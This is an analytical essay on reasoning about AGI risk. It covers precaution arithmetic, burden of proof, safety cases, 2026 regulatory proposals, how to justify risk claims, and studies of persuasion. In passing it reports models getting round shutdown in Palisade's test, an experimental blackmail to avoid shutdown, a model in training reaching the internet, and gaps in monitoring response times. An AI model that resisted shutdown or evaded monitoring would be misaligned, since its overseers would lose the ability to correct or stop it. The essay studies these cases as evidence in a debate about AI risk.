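A claim can justify a precaution without deserving belief. If someone thinks the danger is 0.2 per cent likely, and a precaution costing 1 unit would prevent a loss of 1,000, she should believe that the danger isn't real but pay for the precaution anyway. If she faced 1,000 unrelated dangers like this one, she would spend 1,000 units. On average, she would waste 998 of them, but the other two would save her 2,000.

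We can't infer what people believe from the precautions they take. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company could have done this even if it thought the model was probably fine.

The threshold rises quickly if a precaution is expensive or may not work. The table assumes a loss of 1,000 units.

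| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss it would prevent | Worth taking if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fully effective | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Cheap but not very effective | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Expensive and fully effective | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| Very expensive and half effective | 300 | 50% | 60% |

Someone who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster can therefore consistently support the first three precautions and oppose the last.

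### Whether any frightening story would do

One objection is that this arithmetic would let anyone demand anything by telling a frightening enough story. A stranger might announce that the Earth will be destroyed unless everyone throws away their microwave ovens. If that loss is a trillion times the value of the ovens, the threshold is one in a trillion, and it is hard to be that sure of anything. Cowen is also suspicious of stories of destruction because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes such stories easier to tell than an account of how society holds together. He also thinks people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism.

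One reply is that we could just as easily invent a story in which throwing away the ovens causes the destruction. The stranger has given us no reason to prefer his version, so the two stories cancel out. Anyone who warns about AI has to give evidence that the danger is more likely than any comparable danger from the precaution.

Halting AI development would also carry real dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but anyone who proposes a halt still has to weigh the lost benefits and the risk that authoritarian states get there first.

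The same arithmetic also shows that many frightening stories don't justify paying for precautions. Suppose someone pays 1 unit to guard against each of 1,000 disasters, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units. She spends 1,000 units to save an average of 10. The probability of each disaster is well below the 0.1 per cent threshold, so she should not have paid to guard against any of them.

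Another way to keep out bad stories is to set an entry test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The story about microwave ovens fails because it isn't plausible. But such a test can also exclude risks that matter. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for research because they did not yet meet its criteria, although an AGI would probably need both abilities to resist its operators.

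These replies don't settle what to do about enormous losses with minute probabilities, and philosophers have no agreed answer. For AGI, the problem arises only if the probability is minute. Even the median superforecaster's figure for extinction by 2100, 0.38 per cent, is almost four times the lowest threshold in the table. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion is making a very confident claim and needs to justify it.

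### The precautionary principle, Thorstad and Bengio

Governments have a rule for acting under uncertainty, called the precautionary principle. In the version they adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone still has to judge whether a measure is cost-effective. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is harmless. Critics object that such a rule can forbid every option, including a ban, because banning a technology may also do harm.

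Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, appeals to the precautionary principle in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He thinks there is a compelling basic case that the race to build AGI could be dangerous, and that with so much at stake we should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. Many of the reassuring arguments he has heard were only intuitions, from people who felt certain but offered no convincing reasoning. He adds that laws and treaties take years or even decades to set up, so it may be too late to start once AGI arrives.

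The arithmetic supports Bengio when a precaution requires little sacrifice. We have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the danger isn't real to turn down a precaution with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but only 40 per cent sure to turn down the last one in the table. We can't decide which precautions to take from the high stakes alone, and Bengio says that a rational decision has to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks.

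Thorstad puts the burden on those who raise the alarm. He thinks the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe is a strong one that needs an equally strong argument. He says the same about policy. His examples include the 2023 summit convened by the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, an AI safety bill passed by California's legislature in 2024. (The governor vetoed it.)

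Thorstad is right about the claim, but a conclusion about policy does not follow so easily from it. Even a weak argument can justify a cheap measure, and a summit is cheap compared with a catastrophe. His better point is that if the argument about AI is doubtful, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of the same money and attention. The cost of a precaution should include whatever else people could have done with the resources, and $600 million could do a great deal elsewhere.

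Thorstad and Bengio are partly answering different questions, since Thorstad is assessing an argument and Bengio is asking what to do while nobody knows whether its conclusion is true. But they also seem to disagree about how good the basic case for danger is, and therefore about which thresholds it meets.

### Whether companies should have to prove that their models are safe

People often assume that a new model is safe unless independent testers find something wrong with it. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post about AI policy, argues that developers should instead have to provide evidence that their models are safe, and that a government body, or an organization it approves, should review that evidence. It gives three main reasons. The possible loss is permanent, whereas caution mainly delays safe AI by some years. Testers may be unable to detect some dangers, especially if the model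 hides them. Developers also have more money, expertise and access than outside testers do.

The post compares this with medicine. In the United States, a drug company has to do extensive research and get government approval before it can sell a new drug.

Critics reply that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so a law that literally required one would ban AI development. A looser law might have little to do with safety. Companies might have to submit thousands of pages that only the largest could afford to produce, or prove something as narrow as that a model never uses racial slurs. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Drug regulators know how to test in a trial whether a drug harms patients, but nobody has an equivalent test for hidden goals. According to the post, there are no concrete answers yet, but one criterion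 might be a nearly full understanding of how a model makes its decisions, which no developer has.

The post also uses the criminal courts' phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", which doesn't fit this problem well because a sensible standard would depend on how much harm the model could do. If the phrase means about 95 per cent sure, it would allow the release of a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, yet be needlessly strict for a model that could do no worse than give bad film recommendations.

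### What a safety case is

Other industries use safety cases to put the burden on the developer without demanding proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. A safety case covers one system in one setting, so a developer can make one without knowing what every possible AGI would be like.

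Suppose a company wants to continue training a model that can write and run code. Its safety case might start from the claim that the training will not cause serious harm outside the company, and support it with three others:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- If it did something dangerous, staff would notice and stop it in time.
- It is unlikely to try.

The company then has to give evidence for each of these claims, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's models were supposed to have no live internet access during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026, a model in training got limited access through a mistake in the network's settings. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

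The claim that a model can be stopped in time needs the same scrutiny. OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But in August, according to Help Net Security, the company was aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those limits still apply, a fast agent could have about an hour to act before anyone gave the order.

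A reviewer also has to ask whether one cause could defeat several safeguards. If each of the three claims has a 10 per cent chance of being false, for unrelated reasons, all three will be false one time in 1,000. But a model that was good at hiding its intentions might get past both the monitoring and the tests of whether it would try to cause harm. If the claims about those two safeguards are always false together, and the third is still independent, all three will be false one time in 100.

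### What OpenAI proposed in September 2026

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

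Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also have their own models attack the test environments to find gaps. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

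The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training. A bigger weakness is that the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. In court, the side with the burden of proof doesn't decide whether it has met that burden. A veto for the head of safety is better than nothing, but she works for the company too.

### Who has to show what in December 2026

OpenAI has since extended its own rules beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI can change these rules when it likes, and companies do rewrite such policies. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models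 with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Some duties are legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

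Federal AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled by 30 November, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Six technology companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to regulate itself. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

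There are also several competing proposals. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft bill from October. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) covers the principles Amodei published on 30 November and a rival bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day as Amodei's.

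| Proposal | Who would have to show what |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | To block a release, the government would have to find an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Developers would have to assess the risks before training, and meet safety thresholds before building more advanced models |
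| OpenAI's proposal (November) | Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each agreed limit on capability |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | No evidence would be enough, because the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI |

The proposals differ most when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. The October draft would not let the government use this power to block the model's release, because the government would have no finding of imminent risk. Either November proposal would make the developer delay the release until it could show that its safeguards were good enough.

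OpenAI's version doesn't specify who would enforce the limits, as InfoCom notes in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator who relied on such figures would have to trust the company on whether its model had reached a limit.

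## Explaining the claim to a non-specialist

A legislator who has to choose between those proposals may know very little about AI. If an adviser tells her that a capable agent would resist being switched off, she can take his word for it or ask him to write down his reasons so that she or someone she trusts can check them.

An explanation can persuade a non-specialist to believe a claim without justifying it. To justify the claim, the explanation must give her reasons that make the claim more likely to be true, and let her judge how good those reasons are. A rough test is to ask whether the explanation would have persuaded her just as well if the claim were false. A frightening film would fail this test, because it could persuade her whether or not the claim were true.

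### What to write down

A justification that an outsider can check has seven parts.

1. The claim, with its strength and scope. Write whether AGI must, probably will or could behave this way, and which systems you mean.
2. The premises, in an order that leads to the conclusion.
3. The support for each premise. Make clear whether it is a proof, an experiment, an incident, an analogy or a guess.
4. The weakest premise, which is usually the one you would attack if you had to argue for the other side.
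5. Whatever you are taking on trust, from whom, and what those people stand to gain.
6. The best objection, in words that the person who makes it would accept.
7. A result that would change your mind, preferably one that could turn up in the next few years.

Working backwards is often the easiest way to find the premises. The writer writes down the conclusion, asks why it would be true, and keeps asking until he reaches things the reader already accepts or will have to take on trust. He can then cross out each premise in turn. If the conclusion still follows, that premise was either unnecessary or part of a separate argument.

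AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a good model for the layout. It presents each argument as a short numbered list of premises, with a few counterarguments underneath. In the first argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals independently, but fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The systems are highly competent, so they gain power and steer the future away from what people value. A reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the premise she rejects. But the summaries give little evidence for each premise and don't identify the weakest one. Eight of the ten include names of people who have discussed the argument favourably, which helps a reader find out more but doesn't explain what persuaded them.

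The introduction to AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* shows how to deal with trust by warning readers that everyone interviewed is concerned about AI risk and works on reducing it at least part of the time. The interviewees therefore know the subject, but they also have an incentive to see the evidence as strong.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is an example of an argument with a conclusion of the right strength. It argues that AI is likely to change every aspect of life very quickly, and that people find it hard to steer rapid change when powerful groups want different things. It concludes only that the result could possibly be very bad for humanity. The first premise still needs support, because it predicts more change in a short time than there has been since our species began. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show what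 an AGI would want.

### Where explanations go wrong

Some writers give a list of claims instead of an argument. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, considers Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster an almost perfect example of this. He objects that nobody has organised it into a single argument, so a reader can't tell which items have to be true for the conclusion to follow. He says he could answer 100 reasons to worry with 100 reasons for optimism. He recommends ignoring such lists completely, which seems too harsh, since an item on a badly organised list can still be right. It would be fairer to ask the writer which items matter most and how they fit together. A long list can also make a case look better supported than it is. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often share evidence or lead to the same scenario, so a reader shouldn't count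 them as ten separate reasons.

An analogy can also take the place of evidence. In what AI Impacts calls the second species argument, humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so AI, which will in effect be a species that does both better still, will dominate humans. One reply it lists is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Comparing AI to a new species is a good way to introduce the worry, but the writer then needs to explain, without mentioning animals, why an AI would want power and how it would get it.

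A listener may also reject the analogy but keep the conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes a speaker who thought AI had genuinely scary potential, especially in military uses, but that comparing it with nuclear weapons was invalid. In another chain, the speaker dismisses talk of existential risk as a reflection of men's anxiety. In this speaker's view, increasingly smart machines threaten men's status, so men try to suppress them. Even if this were true of everyone who worries about AI, it wouldn't show that the machines were safe.

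Sometimes the only support for a claim is the speaker's respect for other people who believe it. In the discussion of Zoellner's post, one participant said that a worry should have something that distinguishes it from everything else people could worry about. Another replied that AI did, because many people he considered smart thought it could be disastrous. That may be a sensible reason for him to worry, but nobody else can judge whether to worry too unless he explains who these people are and how they could know.

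In the same discussion, a participant moved from "could" to "will" in what they called the trivial argument that doom is likely. They wrote that AI won't have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give present kinds of AI any particular values, and the people developing it mostly don't see this as a real problem. If nobody can choose an AI's values, they could be unfriendly, but to conclude that they will be, we also need a reason to think that training rarely produces friendly ones. The same distinction confused a reader of AI Impacts' list, who couldn't tell whether the arguments were supposed to show that an existential risk was possible or that it was likely. The reader assumed they were meant to show it was likely, and often answered that they didn't.

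Writing less can make these problems worse. Zoellner thinks a strong argument should fit into a sentence or two, because each extra detail is another chance to be wrong. A reply to him points out that leaving premises unstated doesn't make an argument more likely to be true. A conclusion that depends on six uncertain premises still depends on all six when the writer mentions only two. Specialists can safely leave out premises they both know, but a non-specialist may not know what is missing.

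Suppose somebody says that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral, and is told in one line that intelligence and goals are independent. A newcomer can't tell from this answer that the claim, known as the orthogonality thesis, is about what is possible, that some philosophers reject it, or that it leaves open what training will produce. She may well conclude that AGI will be immoral. One-line answers are more useful against proposals with an obvious flaw, such as a law requiring every AI to be aligned when nobody knows how to comply with it.

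Brief warnings also tend to keep the most vivid details, such as the claim that an AI would use our atoms as raw material. A reader might object that rocks have plenty of atoms and are easier to collect. The argument doesn't depend on this detail, but if it is the only part she can check, she may stop believing the rest.

### A worked example

Here is a poor justification for the claim that a capable AI agent would tend to resist being switched off.

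> Any superintelligent AI will fight to survive, just as every living thing does. Nobel Prize winners have warned us about AI, and it has already blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. As one expert put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

A better one might read as follows.

> If companies build capable AI agents without training them to accept shutdown, I expect many of those agents to resist it when it would stop them finishing a task. By an agent I mean a system that chooses actions for their expected results. An agent usually can't finish a task once it is off, and a capable agent would know this and could often do something about it. It would then try to stay on unless it cared more about something else, such as obeying the person at the switch, and I wouldn't count on that without the right training. You can judge most of this reasoning yourself, but for how agents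 behave in practice I rely on a 2025 test of thirteen models by Palisade, a research group. Three of the most capable models got round a shutdown about nine times in ten to carry on with some maths problems. I haven't repeated the test, but critics mostly accept the figures. I'm least sure what agents would care about most. When told to allow shutdown, two of those three models almost always did. Critics say the models were only unsure which instruction came first, and they may be right, but nobody has tested an agent with a goal of its own and a real chance to escape. I'd change my mind if agents that had learned a goal in training, but had never learned to accept shutdown, still let people switch them off. I'd worry more if clear instructions worked less well on each new generation.

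The poor version makes a claim about every superintelligent AI, so a single counterexample refutes it. The comparison with living things relies on evolution, which made animals afraid of death but has had no such effect on machines. The prize winners' warnings are about AI in general. The blackmail happened in an experiment, and its victim was fictional. The line about coffee gives the only reason worth developing, but that reason shows only that staying switched on is useful.

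The better version starts with a condition, so an agent that developers have trained to accept shutdown is not a counterexample. "Many" is still vague, and a reader could fairly ask for a percentage. She can test the premises by looking for exceptions, such as an agent whose work would continue without it. That agent has no reason to keep running, which is why the writer says that an agent "usually" can't finish.

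The writer leaves out the theorems about power-seeking because most readers couldn't check them and they don't establish which goals training produces, although they would make the text sound more authoritative. He does mention that two of the models almost always obeyed when told to allow shutdown. This weakens his case, but a sceptic could easily find it, and a reader who heard it from the sceptic first would wonder what else he had left out. The final paragraph describes feasible experiments that could show he is wrong.

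### The same for a claim of safety

A poor justification for the opposite view is just as easy to write.

> AI is only a tool. It does what people program it to do, and if it ever goes wrong we can pull the plug.

This claim about every AI is based on a definition of a computer. It also assumes that nobody has given the machine a reason, or the means, to stop people from unplugging it. A more careful writer could say the following.

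> I expect the next generation of AI agents to let people switch them off, provided that developers train them to and their instructions are clear. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model complied at once in all 1,000 runs when told that shutdown came before everything else. The company was testing its own product, and I am taking its word for the result. My weakest assumption is that agents will keep obeying as they become more capable, since shutdown would only have stopped Gemini from finishing some maths problems. An agent with a goal of its own might obey in tests but not afterwards. I'd give up the claim if an agent that had passed every test then avoided a real shutdown.

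Someone could accept both of the careful versions, because one is about agents that developers haven't trained to accept shutdown and the other is about agents that they have. The two writers might still disagree about whether the training would last, but they could look for evidence on that question. The two poor versions contradict each other, and a reader who had only those wouldn't know how to decide between them.

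The wording of the safety figure also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that harm may sound more likely when the risk is described as a 10 per cent chance of harm than as a 90 per cent chance of no harm. It recommends stating the chance of harm, because stating the chance of no harm may encourage people to take risks. A justification can give both, so this one could add that Gemini's true failure rate under the same conditions might still be as high as about three in 1,000.

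### How people respond to explanations

Most research on explanations of AI risk measures whether they persuade people. For example, Field included a reading experiment in the survey of AI experts described earlier. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that future AIs will be tools without goals, then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 of the about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022.

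| Passage | What it contained | How the experts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | A leading AI researcher's summary of fears about alignment | They received it most favourably of the four, but their views did not clearly change |
| Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | An influential warning that concentrates on other technologies | No clear change in their views |
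| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future | Much the same as for the news article |
| Will Knight's article in *WIRED* | News about blocking the misuse of AI, with no mention of AGI or extinction | No clear change in their views |

Participants moved slightly towards concern overall, but the shift was too small to rule out chance, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may find it hard to change them. That could be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. One participant complained that the reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

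Gates had already helped run a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, in which about 28 machine-learning researchers rated eight articles and talks. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They liked Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking least, although it was one of the most direct arguments for existential risk. Several wanted more empirical evidence and less philosophy. One reader noticed that some of the best-liked pieces made weaker claims about existential risk, so the researchers may have found them easier to agree with. The researchers also knew who had written each piece. Another reader thought the study assumed the arguments were right and only needed better framing.

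AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated it from 1 to 5 and made a new estimate. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. Every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3.

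One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. Some of them may have meant that AI probably would change music, but a good rating doesn't show that readers found a reason to believe the conclusion. One person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26 per cent to zero.

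In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. Including the best objection, as a good justification requires, may therefore persuade fewer people than leaving it out. A reader of the results suggested putting a reply after each counterargument, which would also give people more to judge.

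Telling people what experts think was the least effective argument for raising their estimates of the risk. Another reader offered a good explanation. The argument included expert estimates of, for example, 5 per cent, but the participants' average estimate was 24 per cent and their median was 11 per cent. Someone who started at 24 per cent and trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate, so the argument may have failed to alarm people because they responded to it sensibly.

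Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people using AI to develop dangerous technologies, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals raised them less. More recent research on the public found a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that, in focus groups held in July and August 2026, the most effective case for safety rules began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes.

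This may be good advice for a campaign, but job losses from AI are not evidence that an AGI would seek power, and someone who supports safety rules to protect her children's privacy may have no opinion about an AGI's goals. Existential risk could also be real even though it is the least effective campaign theme. Nor would a better explanation of the danger win over everyone who doubts it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26 per cent of people who rejected the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Hinton and Altman signed. Their most common reason, given by 36 per cent of them, was that other problems mattered more.

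Newcomers are the easiest people to persuade, at least in the short term. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and a discussion with Kestin and audience questions took another 48. Respondents estimated the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who responded both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band.

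| How much people already knew about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The people who knew only a little also gained the most confidence in their answers. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker who was wrong might have the same effect. Nobody surveyed a similar audience after a talk by an equally able sceptic, and this audience had chosen an event with an alarming title. We can't learn much from only ten self-described experts, though already knowing the objections would be one reason for their estimates not to change.

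Many people now get their first explanation of an unfamiliar subject from AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) suggests that such summaries may be most persuasive on subjects their readers know little about, where a slanted account is hardest to notice. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that talks to people about AI risk and asks them to rate it on a scale that goes up to "completely changed my mind". Its maker is mostly worried that the people who respond may be unrepresentative. Another problem is that improving a chatbot by this score makes it better at changing minds whether or not its reasons are sound. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, too little time to check much of it, and 79 per cent reported more concern afterwards.

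### Questions to ask an expert

A listener who has no written justification can still get most of the seven parts by asking the expert for them, whether the expert thinks AGI will be dangerous or harmless.

- Do you mean that AGI must be like this, probably will be, or could be? A good answer also covers which systems the expert has in mind and what would have to be true of them.
- What are the steps between what we know now and your conclusion?
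- Which of those steps are you least sure of?
- What is your evidence for that step? If it is an experiment, ask what instructions the system had, who supplied its goal, and how often it behaved this way.
- Which parts could I check myself, and whose word would I be taking for the rest?
- Who is the best-informed person who disagrees with you, and what would she say?
- What would you expect to see in the next few years if you were wrong?
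- Have you made predictions like this before, and how did they turn out?
- Do you gain anything if I believe you?
- What do you want me to do about it, and would you still recommend it if you were half as confident?

If the listener has time for only one question, it is probably most useful to ask which step is least certain. Anyone who has thought hard about AGI should have an answer, and the listener can then ask other experts about that step. If the expert says every step is certain, the listener should ask what an informed critic would say, then look up the critic's reasons herself.
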